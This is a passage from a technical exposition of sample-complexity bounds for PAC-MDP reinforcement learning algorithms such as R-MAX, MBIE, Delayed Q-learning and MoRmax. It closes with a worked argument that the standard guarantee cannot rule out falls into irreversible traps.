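Now suppose that Pr(W) is less than ε/(2V_max), a threshold of 0.005 when V_max = 10 and ε = 0.1. The last term is then less than ε, so the learner's policy is within 4ε = 0.4 of optimal. A designer who wants a shortfall of at most 0.1 must use ε = 0.025, which lengthens the window to 60 steps and lowers the threshold to 0.00125.

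If Pr(W) is 0.005 or more, the policy may be poor, but the learner has at least a 1 in 200 chance of escaping or changing a value within the next 46 steps. Each such event therefore takes at most 200 windows, or about 9,200 steps, on average. The third condition allows only ζ of these events in the whole run. A learner that took many more than 9,200 × ζ steps with Pr(W) this high would almost certainly exceed that limit, so the number of such steps is bounded. The factor ln(1/δ) allows for unlucky runs in which the events are slower to occur. The final probability is 1 − 2δ because one δ covers a failure of the three conditions and the other covers these unlucky runs.

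The proof gives a very loose bound. In the three-state chain, two visits to a state-action pair are enough to learn it exactly, so the conditions hold with m = 2 and ζ = 12. Even without the constant and the factor ln(1/δ), the bound is about 110,000 steps, while the trace contained 11 counted mistakes. The gap is this large because the bound must also hold in environments where each window has a 1 in 200 chance of a discovery, whereas nearly every step in the chain was a discovery.

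### Choosing m

The third condition is easy to check for R-MAX. Every escape adds a visit to a pair that has fewer than m, and a pair with m visits stays in K permanently, so there are at most SAm escapes. The action values change only on escape steps. Optimism holds, up to small errors in estimation and planning, because R-MAX treats each unknown pair as at least as good as it really is. The remaining step is to choose m large enough that the estimates for known pairs are accurate.

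Small errors in a model accumulate over the planning window, so the estimates have to be much more accurate than ε. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) gives an explicit limit for this step. Suppose every estimated reward is within ε(1 − γ)²/2 of its true value, and the absolute errors in the transition probabilities for each state-action pair, summed over all next states, are within the same limit. Then the value of any stationary policy in the model is within ε of its true value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.0005.

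The number of visits follows from standard inequalities about random samples. After m visits, and except with probability δ′ for each estimate, the error in the average reward is at most

√( ln(2/δ′) / (2m) )

and the total error in the transition probabilities is at most

√( 2[ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′)] / m ).

Setting δ′ = δ/(2SA) keeps the chance of any error among all the pairs below δ.

The second formula is the source of a factor of S. The total error in a distribution is small only if the estimated probability of every set of next states is accurate, and S states have 2^S − 2 subsets apart from the empty set and the full set. The logarithm of that number is about 0.69S, so m grows in proportion to the number of states:

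m = O( (S + ln(SA/δ)) V_max² / (ε²(1 − γ)²) ).

For 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, an error limit of 0.0005 requires about 630 million visits to each pair. If each pair can lead to at most two next states and the learner knows this, 83 million are enough. Both values of m are too large to use R-MAX in practice.

These inequalities normally require independent samples, but a learner's samples may not be independent, because an unlucky outcome can affect whether it ever tries that state-action pair again. Strehl and colleagues note that the inequalities still hold, since each new outcome depends only on the current state and action.

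The bound for R-MAX follows by multiplication. There are SA pairs with m visits each, so ζ = SAm, and the theorem multiplies this by V_max/(ε(1 − γ)) and logarithms. With V_max = 1/(1 − γ), and ignoring the logarithms, the number of counted mistakes is at most of the order of

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

This is a polynomial in the required quantities, so R-MAX is PAC-MDP.

### MBIE: optimism that shrinks with evidence

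R-MAX does not use the data it collects about a state-action pair until the m-th visit. *V-MAX* (Rao and Whiteson, 2012) gives an example with a single state and two actions, one of which always gives the maximum reward and the other none. R-MAX continues to value the worthless action at the maximum until it has tried it m times. This matters for safety as well as efficiency, because R-MAX would also try an action m times if it did harm every time.

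Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) uses data from the first visit onward. It plans as if the most favourable values in its confidence intervals for rewards and transition probabilities were true. For transitions, it moves some probability from the worst next states to the best one. Suppose an action has led equally often to a state worth 10 and a state worth 2, for an average of 6. If the interval allows a total error of 0.4 across the two probabilities, MBIE moves 0.2 to the better state and gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. As visits accumulate, the interval shrinks and the value falls towards 6.

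Strehl and Littman also analyse a simpler variant, MBIE-EB, which plans with the plain estimates and adds an exploration bonus:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a).

The bonus halves each time the number of visits quadruples. The proof uses β = √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2)/(1 − γ), which is large enough to keep the values optimistic with high probability.

In the example with two actions, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proof for MBIE-EB requires m to be at least about 190 million, which makes β about 34. R-MAX with the same m would take the worthless action 190 million times. MBIE-EB stops taking it after about 1,200 tries, when the bonus has fallen to 1, which is the difference between the two rewards.

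The bounds do not show this advantage. Strehl and Littman's bound for both versions of MBIE matches the one for R-MAX except in the logarithms, where it is slightly worse because the confidence intervals must hold after every visit, not only the m-th. The bounds describe the hardest environments, where actions differ so little that MBIE also needs nearly all m visits to tell them apart. Strehl and Littman left open how to quantify the gain in easier environments. They also found that MBIE performed better in experiments with a very large or infinite m, so the limit on data is needed mainly for the proof.

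Exploring less can also slow learning, as Rao and Whiteson found when they compared algorithms over 25,000 steps on two small test problems. In SixArms, where a learner can always return to the start from a mediocre option, MBIE-EB collected far more reward than R-MAX. In Anchor, however, three of the four states give moderate rewards for staying put, and the only way to reach the best state is an action that gives no reward and rarely succeeds. The moderate rewards drew MBIE-EB away from that action, and it took much longer to reach its best performance than V-MAX, Rao and Whiteson's own algorithm.

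V-MAX values a state-action pair visited n times at a weighted average of the estimate from the data, with weight n/m, and the maximum value, with weight 1 − n/m. After one try, the worthless action already ranks below the other. Rao and Whiteson prove the same bound for V-MAX as for R-MAX, so an algorithm can use early data without weakening the guarantee.

The experiments provide less evidence about the guaranteed versions of these algorithms than they seem to. The best-performing bonuses for MBIE-EB in SixArms used a β of at most about half the maximum value. For a problem of that size and δ = 0.05, the proof needs β to be at least 1.9 times the maximum value, so the theorem does not cover the settings that worked well.

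### Delayed Q-learning: no stored model

R-MAX and MBIE both store a model of the environment, with up to S²A transition counts. *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl and Li, 2006) showed that a learner can be PAC-MDP without storing a model. Its algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, keeps only an action value and a few counters for each state-action pair, so its memory grows with SA instead of S²A.

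Each action value again starts at 1/(1 − γ). Whenever the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it adds r + γV(s′) to a running total, where V(s′) is the highest current action value in s′. After m visits, it divides the total by m and adds a small bonus ε₁. The result replaces the old action value only if it is at least ε₁ lower. In either case, the learner discards the total and starts again.

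In the three-state chain with m = 2 and ε₁ = 0.1, two visits to left in state 1 both give 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. Adding ε₁ gives a new value of 9.3, which the learner accepts because it is 0.7 below the old one. When the value of right in state 1 later falls, the 9.3 is out of date. R-MAX would recompute it from stored counts, but Delayed Q-learning has no record of where left led and must take that action twice more. To prevent endless attempts, a flag switches off updates for a state-action pair if an attempt fails and no action value has changed since the attempt began. Any later change to an action value switches updates back on.

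The proof uses the same theorem with a different K. A pair belongs to K if its action value is at most 3ε₁ above the result of a one-step look-ahead that uses the true rewards and transition probabilities and the current values. The learner cannot identify these pairs, but the theorem does not require it to. Each successful update lowers an action value by at least ε₁, and no value can fall below 0, so each pair has at most 1/(ε₁(1 − γ)) successful updates. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proof sets ε₁ to about 0.0033, which allows 3,000 updates per pair. With high probability, a pair outside K gets an update within 2m visits, so the cap on updates also limits the number of escapes.

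Because Delayed Q-learning averages a single number instead of estimating a whole distribution, its m grows only logarithmically with S. This removes one factor of S from the bound but raises the powers of 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ). Kakade had asked whether learning to act well takes as much data as learning how the whole environment works, and this result showed that it takes less, at least as the number of states grows. Strehl and Littman report that both versions of MBIE collect much more reward in practice than Delayed Q-learning.

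Strehl and Li describe optimism as useful for "safe exploration", by which they mean exploration directed at actions that can give the learner information. Their algorithm has no means of avoiding unsafe states.

### What the proof requires

The proof needs a limit on rewards that is known in advance, since otherwise no starting value would be sure to be optimistic. It does not need resets or for every state to be reachable from every other. Its other assumptions are more restrictive than the reward limit, and the three-state chain shows what happens when each one fails.

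The learner must have a finite list of states and visit them repeatedly. If a helicopter's state includes its exact position and speed, the helicopter will almost never be in the same state twice, so no count will reach m. Strehl and colleagues point out that similar proofs exist for some continuous environments, but those proofs assume that the dynamics take a particular form, such as linear equations.

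The learner must also observe its state fully. If a sensor cannot distinguish state 2 from state 3, the learner combines its visits to the action right in both states, although that action gives a reward of 0 in one and 1 in the other. The average reward then depends on how often the learner was in each state during the first m visits, and more data will not correct it.

The rewards and transition probabilities must stay fixed. If the reward in state 3 dropped to 0 after step 14, R-MAX would keep taking right in that state forever, because it no longer records what happens. Returning to state 1 and taking left would be worth 1.62 from state 3, so every later step would be a counted mistake.

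Finally, the learner must be free to try every pair that looks promising. The number of mistakes is limited only because the learner tries the pairs it overvalues and learns their true values. If an operator blocks right in state 2 and the learner does not record the blocked attempts as visits, the action's value stays at 10 and the learner remains in state 2, choosing it forever. If the operator instead removes the action from the learner's list, R-MAX will settle on left in state 1 and the guarantee will hold, but only relative to the best remaining policy. The operator must also know beforehand which actions to remove, because R-MAX gives an untried step off a cliff the same value of 10 as an untried step towards the reward.

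## How many samples are needed

The 2009 analysis by Strehl and colleagues gave the two best upper bounds then known on the number of counted mistakes. Without constants and logarithms, they are

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) for R-MAX, and

SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) for Delayed Q-learning.

Delayed Q-learning has the smaller bound only when S is greater than 1/(ε(1 − γ)²), which is 1,000 states for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

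For a robot on a grid of 25 squares with four actions (S = 25, A = 4), again with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² mistakes for R-MAX and 10¹⁴ for Delayed Q-learning. Strehl and colleagues also proved a lower bound proportional to (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ). Ignoring the logarithm, this expression equals 10⁴ for the grid.

An upper bound means that a particular algorithm needs at most that many samples in every environment of a given size, while a lower bound means that every algorithm needs at least that many in some environment of that size. The gap between 10⁴ and 10¹² turned out to have two causes: the algorithms used more samples than necessary, and the problem was harder than anyone had proved.

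### A slightly better action among many

Strehl and colleagues' lower bound uses an environment with S − 2 decision states. In each state, one action always gives a reward of 0.5 + ε. Every other action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, except that each state may have one action that gives 1 with probability 0.5 + 2ε. After each outcome, the learner moves to a random decision state.

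The learner can find a favourable gamble only by trying each one until its record of wins stands out. After n tries, the observed frequency of wins typically differs from the true probability by about 0.5/√n. If ε = 0.01, a favourable gamble wins 52% of the time instead of 50%. The typical error is five percentage points after 100 tries, which hides this two-point difference, but only half a point after 10,000. Each gamble therefore needs about 1/ε² tries. Results in one state provide no information about another, so the total is proportional to SA/ε². The logarithm contains S because the learner has to be right in all the states at once, so its chance of failure in each can be only about δ/S.

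The proof covers only learners that act deterministically and change their policy only in the state they have just visited. Strehl and colleagues expected the result to hold without these restrictions. They left out the dependence on 1/(1 − γ) to simplify the analysis.

Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, removed the restrictions and raised the lower bound to the order of

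SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) × ln(1/δ).

In this environment, a choice leads either to a state with the maximum reward or to a state with none, and the learner stays there for a long time. The two outcomes therefore differ in value by about 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. An action can be better by more than ε even if it raises the chance of the good outcome by only a small multiple of ε(1 − γ). Detecting that advantage takes about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) tries.

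The remaining factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from a waiting state, where actions make no difference and the learner spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps before it reaches the choice. If the learner is going to choose wrongly, its value is already too low while it waits, so every waiting step counts as a mistake. For the grid, this gives 10,000 tries per action, ten counted mistakes per try and 100 state-action pairs, or 10⁷ mistakes. In this construction, one of the three factors of 1/(1 − γ) therefore comes from how mistakes are counted, not from a need for more data.

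### How the upper bounds came down

*Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) modifies R-MAX to remove its extra factor of S. R-MAX needs transition estimates that are accurate for any values the next states might have. The modified algorithm, MoRmax, needs them to be accurate only for the values its own planning produces, so the number of visits it needs grows only logarithmically with S.

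The statistical argument works only if the values are fixed before the data arrive, so MoRmax keeps collecting fresh batches of m visits. It considers a new update to a pair only if the pair's value has fallen noticeably since the last one, which limits the number of updates. This gives a bound of SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶), or 10¹⁰ for the grid. The bound shows that an algorithm can store S²A transition probabilities without needing that many samples, which some researchers had doubted. It also shows that the cubic dependence on 1/ε is avoidable, which Strehl and colleagues had posed as an open question.

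Lattimore and Hutter then reduced the power of 1/(1 − γ) by accounting for how much outcomes vary. Suppose a learner is estimating the probability p of staying in a state that it rarely leaves. An error in p affects all later steps, so the resulting error in the value is about 1/(1 − γ)² times as large. When γ = 0.9, the learner needs p to within 0.001 to get the value within 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, requires about a million visits. Bernstein's inequality includes the variance p(1 − p), which is below 0.1 here because p is above 0.9, so about 100,000 visits are enough.

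A similar reduction is possible over whole paths. If the variance at every step were as large as the squared maximum value, the discounted total variance along a path would be 1,000 for γ = 0.9. Lattimore and Hutter use an older result showing that the total is at most 1/(γ²(1 − γ)²), or about 123.

Lattimore and Hutter's upper bound for a version of the optimistic algorithm UCRL is SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³), which matches their lower bound apart from logarithms. However, the upper bound assumes that each state-action pair has at most two possible next states and that the algorithm knows which two. Without that assumption, S² replaces S. In the abstract of the published version, they describe the bound as linear in the number of non-zero transition probabilities. This number is close to SA when each action has few possible outcomes, as on a grid, and reaches S²A when every action can lead to any state.

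Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, achieved the matching rate with no condition on next states, but only for small ε. Their algorithm first learns a rough estimate of V*. It then uses new data to estimate only the difference between that estimate and V*, which varies less and so takes fewer samples. Learning the rough estimate also takes samples, and their number becomes negligible only when ε is below some inverse polynomial in S, A and 1/(1 − γ). The theorem does not specify the polynomial, so we cannot tell from it whether ε = 0.1 is small enough for the grid.

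A simpler version of the algorithm works for every ε, with (1 − γ)^5.5 in place of the cube. At γ = 0.9, its rate is better than Lattimore and Hutter's general rate only when there are more than 316 states, although Zhang and colleagues say that this version beats all earlier algorithms.

| Result | Rate, without logarithms | Condition | 25-square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning (2009 analysis) | SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | None | 10¹⁴ |
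| R-MAX (2009 analysis) | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | None | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| MoRmax | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | None | 10¹⁰ |
| Zhang and colleagues, simpler version | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)^5.5) | None | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Lattimore and Hutter, general | S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | None | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| Lattimore and Hutter, restricted | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | Two known next states per pair | 10⁷ |
| Zhang and colleagues, full version | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | Small enough ε | 10⁷, if 0.1 qualifies |
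| Lower bound, 2012 | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | Any learner | 10⁷ |
| Lower bound, 2009 | SA/ε² | Two restrictions on the learner | 10⁴ |

The cube of 1/(1 − γ) is less severe than it looks because of the scaling issue Kakade raised. If the designer tolerates a shortfall of a fixed fraction e of the maximum value, then ε = e/(1 − γ), and the matching rate becomes SA/(e²(1 − γ)). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 then multiplies the rate by 10 if e is fixed at 1%, compared with 1,000 if ε is fixed at 0.1.

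### Episodes and simulators

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that about SAH³/ε² episodes of H steps each, or SAH⁴/ε² steps in total, are enough to find a policy within ε of optimal. With H = 10, the grid would take 10⁷ episodes, or 10⁸ steps. One factor of H arises because the transition probabilities may differ at each stage of the episode, so the learner has H separate tables to estimate.

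Several earlier algorithms had the same rate, but only after a minimum number of episodes, called the burn-in, which the 2023 result doesn't have. According to Zhang and colleagues' comparison, UCBVI, the first algorithm to reach optimal regret for large samples, has a burn-in of S³AH³ episodes, or about 60 million for the grid. UCB-Advantage has a burn-in of S⁶A⁴H²⁷, or about 6 × 10³⁷ for the grid. An algorithm can therefore be "asymptotically optimal" without that ever mattering in practice.

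*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) provides matching lower bounds for finding a good policy and for the number of bad episodes. These bounds include the full factor of S, the number of states, only if the horizon H is long enough. For example, with 4 actions and 25 states, H must be at least 13. The episodic results do not carry over directly to the discounted setting because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a near-optimal episode can contain steps that are not near-optimal.

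A simulator does not improve the worst-case rate. Azar, Munos and Kappen, in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner with a simulator (a generative model) can estimate the optimal action values to within ε from about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples, again ignoring the logarithm. This is a count of samples rather than mistakes, but it has the same form as the best bounds for a learner that has to reach each state on its own. In the worst case, the main benefit of a simulator is that mistakes in it do no harm.

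### Why confidence is cheap and accuracy expensive

In all these bounds, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, although the PAC-MDP definition allows polynomial growth. Reducing δ from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000 multiplies ln(1/δ) by 3.3, while reducing ε by the same factor of 1,000 multiplies the best bounds by a million.

For the gambles in the lower bound, extra data reduces the probability of failure much faster than it reduces the smallest difference the learner can detect. Suppose a batch of tries is large enough to identify the better of two gambles nine times out of ten. If the learner collects 11 independent batches and takes a majority vote, it is wrong only if at least six batches point to the worse gamble. The probability of that is about 3 in 10,000, so 11 times the data makes failure more than 300 times less likely. If the learner instead used all the data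 to look for a smaller difference at the same 90% reliability, it could detect one only √11, or about 3.3, times smaller.

Lowering δ requires few extra samples, but δ covers only the risk of unlucky samples. If one of the proof's assumptions is false, the chance of failure may be far higher than δ, and choosing a smaller δ will not reduce it.

### What the numbers mean in practice

If the robot on the grid made one mistake per second, 10⁷ mistakes would take 116 days and 2.5 × 10¹² would take 79,000 years. The larger figure comes from the loose 2009 proof for R-MAX, and the smaller one applies to the hardest environments of that size, so neither is a forecast. Strehl and colleagues warn that their worst-case bounds can be too conservative for the environments people meet in practice.

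The missing constants can also be large. With δ = 0.05, Szita and Szepesvári's formula for m requires about 35 billion visits to a single state-action pair before MoRmax first updates its model of that pair. That is more than the 10¹⁰ in the table for the whole run. R-MAX needs about 3 billion visits per pair for the same target, according to Strehl and Littman's error limit. MoRmax has the better rate, but on such a small grid it needs more visits to a pair before its first update. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for predicting how much a particular system will use. For example, doubling the number of states doubles MoRmax's bound and quadruples R-MAX's.

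Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, argues that PAC-MDP algorithms explore too much and earn little reward for a long time. He notes that papers proposing them rarely report experiments, or do so with parameters tuned until the guarantee no longer applies. In his own test on a five-state chain with γ = 0.95, MBIE performed reasonably only with parameter settings its guarantee did not cover. The maximum value in that chain is 20, so any policy satisfies a guarantee with ε of 20 or more.

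Kawaguchi relaxes the target instead. His algorithm plans as if the next h tries of each action would all lead to the best possible next state. With h = 1, after 99 real tries, the imaginary one has a weight of only 1%. MBIE's confidence intervals shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which is still about 10% at that point, before constants. Kawaguchi's learner therefore stops exploring much sooner, and it collected more reward on the chain. However, it only has to match the best policy it could compute from a model it could reach with h more samples. For small h, that policy may be much worse than the true optimum.

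### Easier environments

Instance-dependent bounds replace the worst case with a measure of how hard the particular environment is, such as the gap between the best action and each alternative. The number of tries needed to detect that an action is worse by 0.5 is proportional to 1/0.5² = 4, even if ε = 0.01 and the worst-case figure is 1/0.01² = 10,000. Steier describes bounds that replace SA with a sum weighted by these gaps, which can be far smaller when the optimal policy is clearly better than the rest.

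Randomness also matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret over K episodes is at most of the order of

√(SAHK × var) + SAH²,

where var measures the variability of outcomes. In a deterministic environment var is 0, so with H = 10 the grid has a regret of about 10,000, however many episodes follow. The worst-case rate √(SAH³K) gives about 316,000 after a million episodes. A similar bound applies when the learner minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. If some policy has no cost at all, the learner's total cost is again of the order of SAH². The algorithm achieves these bounds without being told that the environment is easy.

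In *Almost Horizon-Free Structure-Aware Best Policy Identification with a Generative Model*, Zanette, Kochenderfer and Brunskill use the variances of rewards and next-state values to reduce the number of simulator queries, without prior knowledge of the environment.

Prior knowledge can also lower the bound for R-MAX. Strehl and colleagues refined the bound to count only the state-action pairs whose starting value is at least V*(s) − ε. If the designer knows enough to start three of the four actions in each state below that level, the bound falls to a quarter of its size.

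However, bounds that depend on gaps or variances are hard to use for planning a trial, because these quantities depend on the unknown probabilities that the learner is trying to estimate. A designer who needs to know beforehand how many mistakes to expect must either make assumptions about the gaps or variances or use the worst-case bound.

### When the states cannot be listed

Rates that depend on S are useless when the state is a camera image, because the number of possible images is enormous. The learner then has to generalise from states it has seen to states it has not, and the rate must depend on some measure of the complexity of the environment or of the learner's hypotheses instead of SA.

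The simplest version describes each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of them. The expected value after an action is then also linear in the features, whatever values the next states have, so the learner can estimate it by regression with d weights instead of a separate entry for every pair. According to Steier, an optimistic algorithm of this kind needs about d³H⁴/ε² episodes. With d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10⁹ episodes for any number of states. The rate for listed states, SAH³/ε², is lower with fewer than 10,000 state-action pairs, so features help only in larger environments.

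Even with features, a learner can need many samples to find a hidden action. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) constructs an environment with only 2 + 2A features and proves that a learner needs on the order of A/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples in it.

A more general measure, the Bellman–Eluder dimension, applies to learners that choose among a class of candidate value functions, such as those a neural network can represent. A candidate is inconsistent if its value for a state differs from the value given by a one-step look-ahead. The dimension is roughly the largest number of times the learner can meet a new distribution of states that exposes an inconsistency not apparent in any of its earlier data. If this number is small, the learner soon stops meeting such distributions, even if there are infinitely many states.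 Steier describes a small Bellman–Eluder dimension as the broadest known condition under which learning with rich function classes takes a polynomial number of samples.

These results depend on assumptions that data can rarely confirm. Realizability requires the class of candidate value functions to contain the true optimal one. Bellman completeness, a stronger assumption, requires the class to also contain the one-step look-ahead from every candidate. This must hold even for candidates that are badly wrong and in states the learner has never visited. Steier notes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice, and warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary deep-network features can produce misleading confidence.

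He suggests, as a partial test, fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the inconsistencies on held-out data grow with the horizon. If they grow, the features are inadequate. If they don't, the test supports the assumption only in the states the random policy reached, and the learner may later explore well beyond them.

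## Why the standard guarantee says nothing about traps

All of these bounds limit the number of mistakes. Falling into a trap may count as only one mistake, because the PAC-MDP definition compares the learner with the best policy available from its current state.

### A pit that costs one mistake

A learner begins in a start state with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 0.5 and returns the learner to the start state. "Jump" gives no reward and moves it to a pit state, where every action gives no reward and leads back to the pit. As before, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The best policy is to stay forever, which has a value of 5. In the pit, every policy has a value of 0, so the optimal value there is 0.

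R-MAX initially values every action at 10. If it breaks the tie at the start by choosing jump, it lands in the pit after one step. That step is a counted mistake, because the learner's policy is worth 0 and the optimal policy is worth 5. In the pit, both policies are worth 0. R-MAX still values the untried actions there at 10 and tries each of them m times, but this exploration adds no counted mistakes, so the whole infinite run contains only one.

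If ties go to stay instead, R-MAX stays m times. Stay is then known, with an estimated value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. Jump's estimated value is still 10, so the learner jumps. With k stays left before the jump, its policy has a true value of 5(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is 5 × 0.9ᵏ below the optimum. This shortfall exceeds 0.1 only for k from 0 to 37, so the run contains at most 38 counted mistakes.

A large m only postpones the jump. For two states, two actions and δ = 0.05, the formulas for m require about 46 million visits to each state-action pair. R-MAX would earn as much as the optimal policy for 46 million steps, then jump because it still had no data on jumping. Only the last 38 steps would count toward its sample complexity.

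This run is excellent by the theorem's standard. The rate for R-MAX allows about 8 billion mistakes in an environment of this size. The run also does well on Strehl and Littman's average loss, because that measure too uses the optimal value of the learner's current state. A learner that jumps at once loses 5 on the first step and nothing afterwards, which averages 0.000005 over a million steps. If it had stayed, it would have collected a reward of 500,000 in that time.

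*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes this kind of standard as measuring regret "relative to prior errors", and points out that a learner in a state where reward is low forever then counts as successful, because all its actions are equally good.

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) found the same gap while designing a safe learner in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. They call a region a "safe island" if the learner can stay there unharmed but knows no safe way out. If no safe way out exists, a learner stuck there can still satisfy the PAC-MDP definition, because even the best safe policy would have to stay. If a safe exit exists but the learner has not established that it is safe, each step it stays may count as a mistake under the definition.

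### The twin environment

A more cautious algorithm cannot both keep the guarantee and avoid the pit, because a second environment can have the same number of states, the same actions and the same reward for staying, but a jump that leads to a summit. The summit gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so jumping is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while staying forever is still worth 5.

If a deterministic learner never jumps in the summit environment, its policy's value is always 4 below the optimum, so every step counts as a mistake and the total is infinite. A deterministic PAC-MDP learner must therefore jump there at some point. Until it does, it sees only the start state and a reward of 0.5 at each step, just as it would in the pit environment. Because a deterministic learner takes the same action given the same history, it also jumps in the pit environment at the same step.

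If the bound allows p mistakes, the learner in the summit environment must jump by step p + 1. Staying for one more step before jumping is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6, which is 0.4 below the optimum, so every stay counts as a mistake.

Choosing at random does little to help the learner avoid jumping. In the summit environment, delaying the jump by one step lowers the value by at least 0.4, so a step at the start is a mistake unless the learner jumps on that step with probability at least 3/4. A run without a jump therefore contains either infinitely many mistakes or infinitely many steps on which the learner had at least a 3/4 chance of jumping and did not. The second case has probability zero, and the guarantee limits the first to probability at most δ. The learner therefore jumps with probability at least 1 − δ in the summit environment, and the same holds in the pit environment.

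Without prior knowledge, therefore, no deterministic learner can both meet the PAC-MDP guarantee in every Markov decision process and avoid every trap. A randomised learner that meets the guarantee can avoid this particular pit with probability at most δ. The argument does not rely on optimism, so it applies to other algorithms as well as R-MAX. It does require a tolerance ε below 4, because at 4 or more a learner could stay forever in the summit environment without making a counted mistake. But an algorithm is PAC-MDP only if it meets the guarantee for every ε.

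Safety is still possible despite this result. A learner that always stays is safe in both environments, and it is also optimal in the pit environment. It fails the guarantee only because the summit might exist. A designer who knows that no state gives a reward above 0.5 can rule out the summit, and the learner then has no reason to jump. Roderick and colleagues note that a learner needs some such knowledge to be sure that even its first step is safe. They also replace the optimal policy in the definition with the best policy in a region that has safe routes back, so their learner does not have to match a policy that depends on an unsafe jump.

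In other environments, such as Kosoy's example, any action might lead to a trap. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) analyses a similar case, in which one action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and the other to "hell", with no reward at all. If each action is equally likely to be the right one, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/2 over T steps, where regret compares the learner with the best policy from the beginning. A learner that chooses by flipping a coin still meets the PAC-MDP guarantee, because it makes at most one counted mistake, even though it ends up in hell half the time.

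A designer therefore has to choose between two standards. Regret measured from the start includes the loss from entering a trap, but no learner can keep it low in every environment. The number of mistakes can be kept low in every environment only because it excludes that permanent loss.

### Larger penalties, resets and a smaller δ

One natural response is to lower the pit's reward. Suppose it is −99 at every step instead of 0, so that falling in has a value of −891 instead of 0. Strehl and colleagues point out that their results extend to any known range of rewards, because the rewards can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the optimal policy. The range is now 100 units wide, so rescaling turns a tolerance of 0.1 into 0.001. The rate for R-MAX contains 1/ε³, so it becomes a million times larger.

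The penalty does not change what R-MAX does, because R-MAX learns about the penalty only by incurring it. The maximum reward is still 1, so R-MAX still values the untried jump at 10 and jumps. The largest possible number of counted mistakes rises from 38 to 87, because the penalty makes more of the steps before the fall count as mistakes.

Telling the learner all the rewards in advance does not solve the problem either. Roderick and colleagues assume that their learner is given every reward and can therefore identify actions that are immediately dangerous. It still has to learn which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later, because it is not given the transition probabilities. In our example, a learner could be told that pits have a reward of −99 and summits a reward of 1 without being told which lies below the ledge.

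A penalty does help a learner that starts with a probability for each possibility. If it thinks the jump leads to the summit with probability q, and to the original pit otherwise, jumping is worth 9q. It jumps only if this is more than 5, so q must be above 56%. With the penalty of −99, q must be above 99.6%. But someone has to supply the probabilities, and the learner's safety depends on how accurate they are. Strehl and colleagues note that computing the best way to explore under such a prior is extremely difficult except in special cases. They adopted the PAC-MDP goal as a less demanding alternative.

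*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies what caution can achieve when losses have no fixed limit. The learner can abstain, and a single action may do irreparable harm. The paper gives a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time when the inputs come from a fixed distribution. It also proves two impossibility results for learners without a mentor, so caution alone is not a general solution.

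Resets limit how much reward the learner can lose in each fall. If the environment returns the learner to the start every 10 steps, an episode that begins with a jump earns nothing instead of 5. But R-MAX can now jump again, and it does so until it has fallen m times and collected m samples, whereas without resets it would fall once and stay in the pit. If each fall destroys a machine or injures someone, resets increase the total harm.

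Plaut and colleagues consider a related proposal, to train a system only in a laboratory where every error is recoverable. They object that a sufficiently general system will still meet new situations after it leaves the laboratory. It then has to decide whether to take an untried action with no reset available.

Choosing a smaller δ to make the learner safer has the opposite effect. The pit environment has no randomness, and the guarantee holds in the run where R-MAX falls. δ limits the probability that the learner fails to learn, and in this environment it must jump to learn. A learner that meets the guarantee must therefore jump with probability at least 1 − δ, so reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the minimum probability of a fall from 95% to 99.9%.

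### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Many exploration results rule out traps by assuming that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel call this assumption ergodicity. Osband and Van Roy call such an environment "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for a stronger condition, in which every policy eventually leads from any state to any other. The pit environment satisfies neither condition, because no action leads out of the pit.

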